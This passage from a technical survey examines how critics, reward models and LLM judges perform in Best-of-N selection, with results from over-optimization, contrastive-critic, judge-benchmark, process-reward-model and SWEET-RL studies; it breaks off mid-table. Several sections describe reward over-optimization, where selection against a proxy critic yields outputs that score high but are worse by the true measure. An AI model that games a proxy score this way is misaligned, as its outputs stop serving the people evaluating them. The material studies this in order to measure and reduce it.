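Aouad and colleagues also show that this rate is achievable. Their construction takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, which reveals the best response in the set.

According to the formula, the divergence budget should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks over-optimization. Gains also grow very slowly with more data, since raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only 40%, and doubling √(log M) would require raising M to the fourth power. As K grows, the formula levels off and never falls, because the theoretical critic uses its data optimally. The formula therefore describes how high the peak can be, while the decline after it depends on a real critic's errors.

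A gold model with 70 billion parameters labeled the data, and the critics had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The group tested each critic on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, took the highest gold gain it reached at any N, and fitted this peak against M. They tested how the peak depends on M, but examined the interaction between M and K only in theory.

For the smallest critic, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, log M 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M 57.1%. The first two are hard to tell apart because √(log M) is nearly a straight-line function of log M over this range, departing from one by at most about 4% of its total rise. Log M fitted slightly better for the smallest critic when the labels were noisy, while √(log M) had a statistically significant advantage for the two larger critics trained on noiseless labels. The experiments are strong evidence that the peak grows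 very slowly with more comparisons, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

### Four different horizontal axes

These studies plot the gold score against four quantities, and each plot answers a different question.

| Horizontal axis | Critic | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N | Same at every point | How many candidates can this critic choose from before the results stop improving? |
| KL divergence | Same at every point | How far can the output move from the policy's usual answers before the results get worse? |
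| Critic size | Different at every point | How much would a larger critic help, given the same data? |
| Number of comparisons, M | Different at every point | How much would more labels help, given the same critic size? |

A plot of peak gain against M can rise steadily even if every critic over-optimizes, because each point uses the best N for its critic. A user who fixed N at 8,192 for all critics could get much worse results.

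### Contrastive critics that selected worse than chance

In a simple enough problem, a formula can replace the gold model and give every candidate's true value exactly. *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (Singh, July 2026) used such a formula to test a kind of critic common in robot control.

A robot's policy receives a goal, such as a position to reach, and proposes actions. A contrastive critic is trained on recordings of past behavior. Given a state and an action, it learns to give goals that the robot later reached higher scores than unrelated goals. The usual test is retrieval AUC, the probability that a goal the robot reached scores higher than an unrelated one. On eight simulated tasks, two versions of the critic had AUCs between 0.96 and 1.00.

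Unlike the retrieval test, best-of-N requires a critic to rank different actions for the same goal. A direct route and a detour may both make the intended goal easy to tell from an unrelated one, so a critic can pass the retrieval test without ranking the direct route higher.

In the problem with exact values, a point moves across a plane by whatever step the critic selects, and the value of a step is minus the remaining distance to the goal. Singh trained separate critics for this problem, on steps no longer than 0.4. The best possible step was always within this training range, but 71% of the candidate steps were longer. Regret is the value of the best candidate minus the value of the selected one, so here it is how much farther from the goal the point ends up than it would have with the best candidate. The results below are for N = 256.

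| Selection by | Mean regret | Selected steps outside the training range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TD-Q | 0.078 | 1% |
| Random choice | 0.570 | 71% |
| Cosine contrastive critic | 0.644 | 60% |
| Hybrid critic | 0.856 | 78% |
| Raw contrastive critic | 0.978 | 94% |

TD-Q is a value function trained to predict, for each action, the reward received plus its own prediction for the next state. The raw critic represents the state and action as one vector and the goal as another, and its score is their dot product. The cosine critic also divides by the vectors' lengths, which keeps the score between −1 and 1. The hybrid learns partly from value predictions but still selects by a cosine score.

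All three contrastive critics had higher average regret than random choice. The cosine critic's excess regret could be due to chance, since its regret had a standard deviation of 0.346 across five training runs, but the raw critic's excess is far too large to be chance. The contrastive critics also showed over-optimization, since the steps they selected had higher critic scores but lower exact values as N grew.

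The contrastive method would work in the ideal case. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the raw score for state s, action a and goal g would be

log( p(g | s, a) / p(g) ) + constant,

where p(g | s, a) measures how likely the robot is to be at g later, with earlier arrival counting for more, and p(g) is how common that goal is overall. For a fixed goal, only p(g | s, a) depends on the action, so the critic would rank actions correctly. The cosine critic lacks this guarantee, because a bounded score cannot in general represent the ratio.

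Trained critics only approximate the ideal score, and they can be badly wrong about actions unlike those in their training data. A larger N makes these errors more harmful, because the selected action comes from nearer the top of the critic's ranking.

### PointMaze and the tasks that failed the check

Realistic control tasks have no formula for the true value of an action, so Singh used three separately trained value functions as a reference and set conditions in advance for trusting them. The value functions had to agree well enough, and the differences between candidates had to exceed the disagreement among the value functions in enough situations.

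PointMaze, in which a point finds its way through a maze, was the only task to pass. Each situation had a pool of 64 candidates, and the analysis covers the 688 of 1,500 situations in which the reference could clearly separate them. The rankings' Kendall correlations with the reference were 0.90 for TD-Q, 0.41 for the raw critic and 0.23 for the cosine critic, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

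Singh also rescaled regret so that 0 corresponds to the reference's choice and 1 to the average candidate. TD-Q scored 0.04, the raw critic 0.66 and the cosine critic 1.15. The raw critic therefore did better than random choice on these candidates, which were similar to its training data.

TD-Q's near-perfect result should be discounted somewhat, because the reference models learn by the same method and may share its errors. Another comparison varied the training method and the network separately. Training a network of the raw critic's form to predict values raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.70, while giving the contrastive critic a more flexible network raised it only to 0.46.

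The differences were much smaller when Singh carried out each selected action in the simulator and then let the same policy take over. The return was higher the sooner the point reached the goal, with a maximum of 1. Compared with random choice, TD-Q raised the return by 0.012, the raw critic by 0.007 and the hybrid by 0.005, while the cosine critic made almost no difference. The gap between TD-Q and the raw critic was small enough to be chance. One poor step probably lowers the return only slightly when a competent policy can correct it afterwards.

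Two tasks with more complex simulated bodies, AntMaze and HumanoidMaze, failed the reliability check. The correlation between reference models averaged 0.55 in AntMaze and 0.42 in HumanoidMaze, below the required 0.70. No critic's selections earned detectably higher returns than random ones in either task. Singh had already excluded a fourth task, AntSoccer, because it lacked both a suitable source of candidates and a usable reference. The evidence on how these critics rank actions therefore comes from one artificial problem and one simple maze.

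### Human judgments and real tasks

A gold model can show how selection magnifies the differences between a critic and the source of its training labels, but not how far that source is from what people want, a limitation Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

One of their examples illustrates the problem. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At N = 10 the critic picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. At N = 100 it picked an answer about a tornado, with a critic score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At N = 30,000 it picked an answer about a pothole, which had the highest gold score of the three, 0.55.

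A gold model trained on human preferences can have similar blind spots. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a gold judge on votes for Reddit stories, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used it to compare policies trained with two kinds of critic, one that gave its verdict immediately and one that reasoned first. The gold judge favored the policies trained with the first kind in seven of eight settings. A different judge compared outputs from two of these settings and favored the same policies in only 42 of 80 cases, which is compatible with no difference. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the gold judge's preferred policy opened with the same line.

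A simulated judge can also hide over-optimization. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the same methods with preferences from crowdworkers, from a single GPT-4 prompt, and from a pool of 13 simulated annotators with a quarter of the training labels flipped. The GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. With the crowdworkers and the noisy pool, the answers improved and then got worse as optimization continued. With the single GPT-4 prompt, they never got worse, and Best-of-1,024 looked much better than reinforcement learning, whereas the crowdworkers ranked reinforcement learning higher.

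Dubois and colleagues suspect that people's inconsistency makes their comparisons worse for training a critic. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization (2025)* also warns that model judges are more consistent than people. Inconsistency cannot fully explain over-optimization, because Gao and colleagues found it even with perfectly consistent labels. Still, a gold-model experiment may not reliably predict the N at which human approval would peak.

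The same rise and fall occurs when humans are the judges. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization policies with varying amounts of optimization against an early reward model. Their labelers preferred the lightly optimized summaries to the originals but liked the heavily optimized ones less. As optimization increased, the reward model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

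Some real tasks have an answer key that gives the true value of each candidate. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a reward model to select among answers generated by a 3-billion-parameter policy on three reasoning benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

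The policy was small and the reward model weak, so the size of these drops may not carry over to stronger systems. Some of the loss may also come from answers that ignored the required format. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong, and not in the required format.

Yu and colleagues then tested whether unfamiliar answers were the cause. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical GSM8K answers, and used its prediction error to measure how unusual an answer was. Subtracting a penalty for unusual answers from the reward model's score raised GSM8K accuracy at N = 512 from 71.5% to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, choosing the most familiar answer gave 22.1% accuracy without using the reward model's score, compared with 1.7% when choosing by that score alone.

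## Tests that give different critics the same candidates

Developers often check an LLM judge by correlating its scores with reference labels over a whole dataset. A judge whose scores correlate well may still fail to pick the best of several answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured both correlation and selection on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different chatbots.

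Each prompt came with four responses. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote three of them, one under a different system prompt, and a 405-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the fourth. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100. The true score was a reference label between 0 and 1 that came with the data.

The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the labels, and Landesberg notes that teams often trust a judge at about that level. Yet picking the response with the highest score recovered only 21.0% of the gap between random and oracle selection. The judge found the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for a random pick.

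### Variation between prompts and within them

Pooling prompts can be as misleading for correlations as it is for ROC curves, because a judge can agree with the labels overall just by recognizing which prompts tend to get good responses. Landesberg therefore split each score into the prompt's average and the response's deviation from it:

score of response i to prompt x = μₓ + εₓ,ᵢ

Each label can also be split into its prompt's average and a deviation from that average. Differences between prompt averages made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Selection depends only on the deviations, and the judge's deviations had a correlation of 0.27 with those of the labels.

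The overall correlation is a weighted sum of a between-prompt and a within-prompt correlation:

r_overall = √(B_judge × B_label) × r_between + √(W_judge × W_label) × r_within

Here B and W are the between-prompt and within-prompt shares of the variance. Landesberg's figures give weights of 0.77 and 0.22 and imply a between-prompt correlation of 0.53. With the within-prompt correlation of 0.27, the overall correlation is 0.47 ≈ 0.77 × 0.53 + 0.22 × 0.27. Agreement within prompts contributes only 0.06 of that 0.47. A judge that gave each prompt the same average score but ordered its responses at random would still have an overall correlation of about 0.41.

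Landesberg also compared five judges on the same 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge. In this small sample, it was a good guide to which judge to choose, since it ranked the five judges in the same order as recovery did, but it didn't reliably indicate how much a judge would help. Recalibrating the scores with an increasing function raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average and left recovery almost unchanged, as expected when only the order of the scores matters.

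Recovery can be misleading too, because it depends on the mix of candidates. The dataset had a fifth, deliberately bad response to each prompt. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the other four apart.

In ordinary Best-of-N, all candidates come from one policy, but the four main candidates here did not. In a pilot with four fresh samples per prompt from a single Llama model, the overall correlation was 0.70 and recovery was only 2.2%. The pilot used just 24 prompts, a different judge and different reference labels, so it is weak evidence that candidates from one policy are harder to rank.

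### Ties and direct comparison

GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available scores. It gave the same score to both responses in 66.5% of pairs, while the reference labels tied in 16.1%. Best-of-N can only pick at random among responses that share the top score. When GPT-5 scored two responses differently, it agreed with the labels about which was better 67.6% of the time.

To find out whether the judge could have distinguished the tied responses, Landesberg had GPT-5 evaluate each of 7,000 pairs in two ways. GPT-5 scored the two responses separately, and it also saw them together and chose the better one or declared a tie.

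| Method | Ties | Agreement on pairs without ties | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied but the labels favored one response. Direct comparison gave a preference in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could therefore tell many of these responses apart, but its separate scores were too coarse to show the difference.

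The recovery figures match a formula from the theory of Best-of-2. If a tie counts as half right, the judge was right on 60.5% of pairs when it scored the candidates separately and on 80.6% when it compared them directly. Doubling each percentage and subtracting 100% gives the corresponding recovery, just as recovery at N = 2 equals 2 × AUROC − 1 on right-or-wrong tasks.

Both figures are somewhat too high, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad response. If the judge got all 500 right under both methods, removing them would lower the recoveries to about 15% and 58%. The advantage of direct comparison would be just as large.

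The evidence is mixed with four candidates. On 3,741 prompts, ranking responses by the available pairwise verdicts raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but hardly any of these prompts had verdicts for all six pairs. When Landesberg ran all six comparisons, direct comparison recovered less than separate scores did: 12.3% against 26.2% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and 68.6% against 79.8% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. Direct comparison also used at least twice as many tokens.

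Breaking ties helps only if the judge breaks them correctly. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores per response cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

### Ten responses from one policy

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced JETTS, a benchmark in which all the candidates for a prompt come from the same policy. It covers ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters, up to eight policies, and eight datasets of math, coding and instruction-following tasks. Each policy wrote ten responses per prompt. One was greedy, meaning the model always took the most likely next token, and the other nine were random samples.

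The benchmark's main measure is normalized helpfulness:

h = (judge's result − greedy result) / (oracle result − greedy result)

Recovery is zero when the judge matches random selection, whereas h is zero when the judge matches the greedy response, which takes a tenth as much compute to generate. Random selection had an average h of −0.193, so (h + 0.193)/1.193 roughly converts h to recovery.

| Critic | h | Approximate recovery |
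| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 31% |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 31% |
| Best outcome reward model | 0.113 | 26% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 19% |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 | 7% |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 | 4% |

Four of the ten judges had a negative h. They selected better than chance, but a user would have done better to take the greedy response. None of the judges reliably improved code, and small judges helped strong policies only with instruction following.

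Results for the two Skywork critics show why the source of the candidates matters. On RewardBench, an earlier test in which critics pick the better of two prepared responses, the 8-billion-parameter critic was only about 4 points less accurate than the 70-billion-parameter one. On JETTS, its h was less than a quarter of the larger critic's. Zhou and colleagues suggest that RewardBench is easier because its paired responses come from different models, so a judge can often identify the better one by its formatting or other aspects of style. Responses from the same policy offer fewer such clues.

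### One original among flawed copies

Long records of an agent's work are harder to judge than single answers. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on the work of research agents, which search for information in many steps and then write a report. A language model inserted one error into an agent's record or report, such as a citation that does not support its claim. Annotators checked that the edited version contained the intended error and that the original did not.

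The resulting benchmark, REFLECT, has 472 pairs. A judge succeeds on a pair if it scores the original higher than the flawed copy. The best judges succeeded on 45.7% of pairs with reasoning errors, 54.5% with tool-use errors and 47.5% with errors in the final report. A tie counts as a failure, so a figure below 50% does not mean a judge was worse than chance.

The group then imitated Best-of-N by putting each original with four to seven flawed copies. The judge succeeded only if it gave the original the highest score. Success rates fell, most of all for the agents' step-by-step records, and the paper calls this a selection gap.

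Some fall in accuracy is inevitable as the group grows, because the judge must prefer the original to every flawed copy. If a judge preferred the original to each copy half the time and the comparisons were independent, it would prefer the original to all four copies only 6% of the time. The comparisons aren't independent, since they share the same original, but each added copy still makes the test stricter. If the judge scores each version separately, its scores don't become less accurate in a larger group. The selection gap is therefore a reason not to treat pairwise accuracy as Best-of-N accuracy, but it isn't evidence that large groups confuse judges.

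REFLECT also differs from Best-of-N in that its candidates are edited copies of one text rather than independent samples from a policy. The edits help show which errors a judge misses. For example, GPT-5.4 detected 37.1% of reasoning errors when it scored the whole record, but 55.7% when it scored the altered step given the steps before it. A single bad step seems to have little effect on a judge's overall score for a long record.

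### Right answers from wrong steps

Best-of-N tests of process reward models on math problems usually check only the final answer, not the steps. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests make weak process reward models look better than they are.

The group, part of Alibaba's Qwen team, compared critics trained on step labels from three sources:

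- For Monte Carlo labels, a language model finished the solution eight times from each step. The step counted as correct if any of the eight attempts reached the right answer.
- For judge labels, a 72-billion-parameter language model checked each step of the same solutions.
- The human labels came from PRM800K, a public dataset.

Each critic then chose among the same eight solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks. Another test, ProcessBench, required each critic to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. Its score, F1, is the harmonic mean of a critic's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones.

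| Training labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the critics in opposite orders. But the Best-of-8 results span only one percentage point, and all of them are below the 66.2% achieved by majority voting, which returns the most common final answer. They are weak evidence that the Monte Carlo critic was the best selector. It is safer to conclude that Best-of-8 could hardly distinguish the three critics, even though they differed greatly in their ability to find errors.

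A comparison of two larger critics, each with 72 billion parameters, supports this. One was an outcome reward model and the other was the group's own process reward model. Their Best-of-8 accuracies were almost the same, at 68.9% and 69.3%, but their F1 scores were 38.9 and 78.3.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Suppose a solution contains two sign errors that cancel out. A critic that misses both errors gets credit for choosing it. A critic that notices them gives the solution a low score and may choose one with a wrong answer instead, which lowers its Best-of-N accuracy. The group checked a sample of solutions with right answers by hand and found faulty steps in a substantial share of them, with a larger share for harder problems.

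Most critics miss such errors. The group tested the critics on the ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but a wrong step. A critic trained on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset of Monte Carlo labels, found the error in 3.8% of cases on average, and the critic trained on human labels found it in 38.2%. Only the group's own two final models exceeded 50%.

Best-of-N accuracy is therefore adequate for a user who needs only the right answer, but it overstates how well a critic checks reasoning, which is what process reward models are trained to do.

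Some process reward models also seem to score mainly the final answer. Four of the public models gave the last step, which usually contains the answer, the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. The group attributes this to developers' habit of optimizing for Best-of-N, but it did not test this by training otherwise identical critics toward different goals.

They recommend reporting a step-level test such as ProcessBench alongside Best-of-N. A critic can improve on both. For its final models, the group kept only the training examples where the Monte Carlo labels and the LLM judge agreed on the location of the error. The 7-billion-parameter version reached 67.6% on Best-of-8 and an F1 of 73.5, better on both measures than any of the three critics in the table.

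### Last, product or minimum

A process reward model gives a solution several scores, and Best-of-N needs one. Developers usually take the last step's score, the product of all the scores or the lowest score. The choice can change the winner, as two invented solutions show:

| Step scores | Last | Product | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.6 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.7 |

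Ranking by the last score selects the first solution, while ranking by the product or minimum of the step scores selects the second. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier steps were correct, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. A critic trained on Monte Carlo labels instead estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from each step. Its last score then takes the whole solution into account, so multiplying the scores would count the same risks several times.

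Zhang and colleagues conclude that the last score suits critics with Monte Carlo labels, while the product or minimum suits critics with labels from people or LLM judges. Their results only partly support this. The table gives Best-of-8 accuracy for four critics scoring solutions from the same 7-billion-parameter policy.

| Critic | Labels | Last | Product | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
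| Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | 65.4% | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo | 64.1% | 64.2% | 64.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.1% | 64.9% | 63.5% |
| Qwen model trained on PRM800K | People | 64.7% | 64.9% | 65.6% |

Using the last score worked best for the first critic but worst for the other two with Monte Carlo labels. The rule also affects which critic looks better, so a Best-of-N test of process reward models tests the critic and the rule together. For example, the Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd beats the one trained on PRM800K if both use the last score, but loses to it if both use the product or the minimum.

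A critic can also choose each step as the policy writes it, so its scores don't need to be combined. The Qwen team had a policy propose eight next steps at a time and kept the one its 72-billion-parameter process reward model scored highest. This solved 66.6% of problems, about the same as the 66.5% solved when an outcome reward model of the same size chose among eight finished solutions. One likely reason is that a correct step doesn't always help solve the problem. A value function is better suited to choosing steps because it predicts whether the policy will eventually succeed.

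### Five next steps from one state

A direct test of a value function is to sample several actions from the same situation and find out which has the highest true value. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) ran this test on critics from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a value function alongside the policy and uses it to estimate advantages.

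The policy was a 7-billion-parameter model solving competition math problems. It sampled five possible next steps from one partial solution. To estimate each step's true value, the group let the policy finish the solution 256 times from that step and counted how often it reached the right answer. Each estimate has a standard error of at most about 0.03. The critic passed if it gave its highest score to the step with the highest true value.

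A random choice would pass 20% of the time. The PPO critic stayed near that level for most of training and improved only slightly. Many reasoning steps hardly change the chance of success, so some of its mistakes must have been choices between nearly equal steps. Such choices cannot explain all of its mistakes, because the group's alternative method identified the best step with high accuracy. Instead of using a critic, that method averages the results of fresh attempts from each step, nine by default.

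The usual check of a value function had not revealed the problem. The critics' explained variance, the share of the variation in results that their predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9, which suggests good training. It was probably this high because, as with Landesberg's judges, much of the variation is between easy and hard problems.

### Four actions and their consequences

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulator, such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. The agent earns a reward of 1 if it finishes within 40 steps and 0 otherwise, so the value of a situation is the probability of success from there.

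Their PPO critic scores situations, not actions. So to rank four actions the policy proposed, the researchers carried out each one in a separate copy of the game and had the critic score the resulting situation. They estimated each action's true value by letting the policy continue three times.

In 195 pairs, two actions from the same situation had different estimated values. The critic ordered 57% of these pairs correctly, which is barely distinguishable from chance in a sample of this size. It did better when its own two scores were further apart:

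| Pairs | Ordered correctly |
| --- | --- |
| All 195 | 57% |
| Lower half by gap between the critic's scores | 53% |
| Top quarter by gap between the critic's scores | 71% |
| One action succeeded in all three continuations, the other in none | 11 of 12 |

The 57% understates the critic's ability, because three continuations are a noisy measure of an action's value. Suppose one action leads to success 60% of the time and another 50%. When three continuations of each give different numbers of successes, the better action has the higher number only 63% of the time, so even a perfect critic would appear wrong on more than a third of such pairs.

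The researchers then used the same critic at every step of 274 test games, always taking the action whose next situation scored highest.

| Method of choosing among the policy's actions | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Single sample | 54.4% |
| Most common of four samples | 56.9% |
| Most common, unless one action finishes the task at once | 59.5% |
| Critic, with the real next situation | 70.4% |
| Critic, with a next situation predicted by a trained model | 66.4% |

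The critic beat taking the most common action by 13.5 points, a gap much too large to be chance. Less than 3 of those points came from spotting an action that finishes the task immediately, so most of the gain came from choices earlier in the game.

Unlike the policy, the critic was given the result of each action before the agent committed to one. If one of the four actions opens a drawer with the missing plate inside, the description given to the critic includes the plate. When Gao and colleagues removed newly revealed objects from the descriptions, success fell from 70.4% to 59.1%. Much of the gain therefore depended on looking ahead in a copy of the game, so the 70.4% does not measure how well a critic could rank actions from the current situation alone.

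The gain from real next situations persisted as training improved the policy, though it was smaller for the best policies. The figures below are for one standard PPO run, with the critic taken from the same stage of training as the policy.

| Training iteration | Single sample | Critic's choice of four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 68.9% | 74.6% |
| 36 | 77.4% | 84.9% |
| 55 | 89.8% | 94.0% |

At iteration 55 the gain was only 4.2 points, but it removed about two-fifths of the remaining failures. Two other training methods also benefited at all three stages, by 3.9 to 15.0 points.

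### Selecting at every turn

The pairwise test is noisy and small gains add up over a game, which helps explain how a critic with 57% pairwise accuracy could raise success by 16 points over a single sample.

Let V(s) be the original policy's chance of success from situation s. Over one game, the changes in V from step to step add up to the final result minus the starting value V(s₀). Averaging over games in which the critic makes the choices gives

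success with selection − success without selection = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where A is the advantage relative to the original policy and the sum runs over the situations that selection leads to. In a game of 20 steps, a total gain of 16 points requires an average advantage of only 0.8 points per step. Three continuations per action could never detect a difference that small in a single situation.

Tasks with several essential steps show the same effect. If a task requires ten correct choices in a row and the policy gets each one right 90% of the time, it succeeds 35% of the time. A critic that raises per-step accuracy to 95% raises success to 60%, while one that lowers it to 85% reduces success to 20%.

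Not every choice has such lasting effects, which may be why selecting a single action in Singh's PointMaze test hardly changed the return. A one-step test like this can make a critic look unimportant even if its choices would matter when repeated.

Repetition can also make a small error serious. Suppose looking around the room again lowers an agent's chance of success by 1 percentage point, and a critic overrates this action by 2 points. In a one-step test, the error reduces the chance of success by only 1 point, because the original policy then takes over and continues the task. If the critic chooses at every turn, the agent may keep looking around until its 40 steps run out.

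Selection at every turn therefore tests each critic in situations that its own earlier choices created, and some of these situations may be unlike anything in its training data. This is a realistic test of how useful a critic is to an agent, but a poor way to compare how well two critics rank actions, because they no longer score the same candidates after their first disagreement. That comparison requires both critics to rank the same actions in the same saved situations, with each action continued enough times to show which action is better.

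## The SWEET-RL experiment with judges that see the reference solution

Zhou and colleagues compared four critics for a coding agent that has to ask its user for missing details, using best-of-N selection at each turn of the conversation. Three of the critics could read the finished program that the user wanted. The comparison appears in their March 2025 paper on SWEET-RL, a method for training such agents. SWEET-RL's own critic had the best curve.

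### ColBench

The tasks come from ColBench (Collaborative Agent Benchmark), which the group built for the same paper. The library task is a small version of its backend programming tasks. In those tasks, the agent starts with a rough description of a Python function of up to 50 lines, along with the function's name and arguments. The agent then has up to ten rounds with the user, and its code must pass ten hidden tests. A second language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, plays the user. It sees the reference code and answers the agent's questions briefly in ordinary language, without writing code.

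The 70-billion-parameter Llama model also wrote the tasks. It wrote functions, descriptions and tests inspired by excerpts from the internet, and the researchers kept a task only if the function passed its tests. There are 10,000 training tasks and 1,000 test tasks, and the researchers inspected the test tasks by hand.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the policy in the Best-of-N experiment, solved 6.9% of the test tasks when it had to submit code at once and 22.4% when it could ask the user questions first. GPT-4o's rate rose from 16.2% to 40.4%.

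One test task asks for a function that decides whether a government should recognize a tribe. The simulated user told one agent that at least 25% of the tribe's population must have the required ancestry, but told another that it was not sure of the proportion. Whether a good question gets a useful answer therefore depends partly on luck. The second agent submitted a function with no ancestry threshold, and it still passed the hidden tests, so even the true score in this experiment is an imperfect measure of what the user wanted.

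### Learning to score messages from whole conversations

SWEET-RL's critic learns from 15,000 recorded conversations between the 8-billion-parameter Llama agent and the simulated user. Each conversation has a final result but no labels for individual messages.

1. Take two conversations about the same task and call the one with the better result "chosen" and the other "rejected".
2. Have the critic give each of the agent's messages a score A(o, a, c), where o is the conversation so far, a is the message and c is the reference solution.
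3. Add up the scores in each conversation.
4. Adjust the critic so that the chosen conversation's total rises relative to the rejected one's.

The loss for one pair is

−log σ( β · Σ A(chosen messages) − β · Σ A(rejected messages) ),

where β is a constant, set to 0.1. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, applied to conversations instead of single answers.

The scores are meant to be advantages. If the user's reply to a given message were always the same, the true advantages in a conversation would add up to the final reward minus the policy's chance of success at the start. Both conversations in a pair start from the same task, so this chance cancels when the loss subtracts one total from the other. (The proof in the paper's appendix omits it, which is harmless for this reason.) But the simulated user's replies vary, so the totals also include some luck.

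The loss depends only on these totals, so moving credit from an agent's second message to its third would not change the loss for that pair. The critic has to learn which messages matter from patterns across many conversations. For example, if questions about upper limits are more common in successful conversations than in failed ones, giving such questions a higher score reduces the loss on many pairs. This does not guarantee that the scores are close to the true advantages, so the critic needs a separate test.

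### A score made of token probabilities

Most critics add a new output layer to a language model and train it to produce a number. SWEET-RL's critic uses the probabilities that a language model already assigns to tokens. For a message of L tokens,

A(o, a, c) = (1/L) · Σ log( π_θ(token) / π_ref(token) ).

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the original language model and π_θ is the copy being trained. Both calculate the probability of each token from the text before it. At the start of training, the two copies are identical, so every message scores 0. If training makes each token of a message 10% more probable, the message scores log 1.1 ≈ 0.095, whatever its length.

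Zhou and colleagues expected this form to generalize better from limited data because it resembles the next-token prediction that language models learn in pretraining. Without the division by L, a long message can get a much larger positive or negative score than a short one just because it has more tokens. When they left the division out, the policy trained with the critic wrote shorter and shorter messages, and its success rate fell to 3.6%.

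Only the critic sees the reference solution. In the library task, asking about a maximum fine is useful only if the hidden function has one. A critic can check this in the reference, but without it can only estimate how useful such questions tend to be.

Hidden information can make it impossible to assign credit from a transcript alone. Zhang proves this with an example in which two possible worlds produce identical records, but the action helps in one and harms in the other. As a control, the survey recommends either arguing that the visible history is sufficient or auditing the credit estimates with access to the hidden state. Comparing SWEET-RL's critic with and without the reference solution is close to such an audit.

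### Training the policy

To train the policy, Zhou and colleagues sample 16 candidate messages at each turn of the recorded conversations and rank them with the critic. They randomly pick a preferred message from the top half and a rejected message from the bottom half. They then apply direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred messages relative to rejected ones without a reward model during the update. This stage requires no new conversations with the user. The policy's input is only the conversation, so it doesn't need the reference solution after training.

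The group offers a theorem to justify training a policy on the judgments of a critic that knows more than the policy does. The theorem concerns policy-gradient updates, a standard method in reinforcement learning, where the advantage determines how strongly to encourage each action. Using the advantage given the reference leaves the average update unchanged, because averaging this advantage over every reference compatible with the conversation gives the ordinary advantage. However, the theorem assumes exact advantages and a policy-gradient update, whereas SWEET-RL uses learned scores and DPO, so the theorem makes the approach plausible but does not guarantee that it works.

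### Four critics and up to 32 candidates

The Best-of-N test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a fixed policy. At every turn, the model proposed N messages, one of the critics picked one to send, and the simulated user replied. With N = 32, a ten-round conversation requires 320 candidate messages.

| Critic | Sees the reference | Training | How it evaluates messages |
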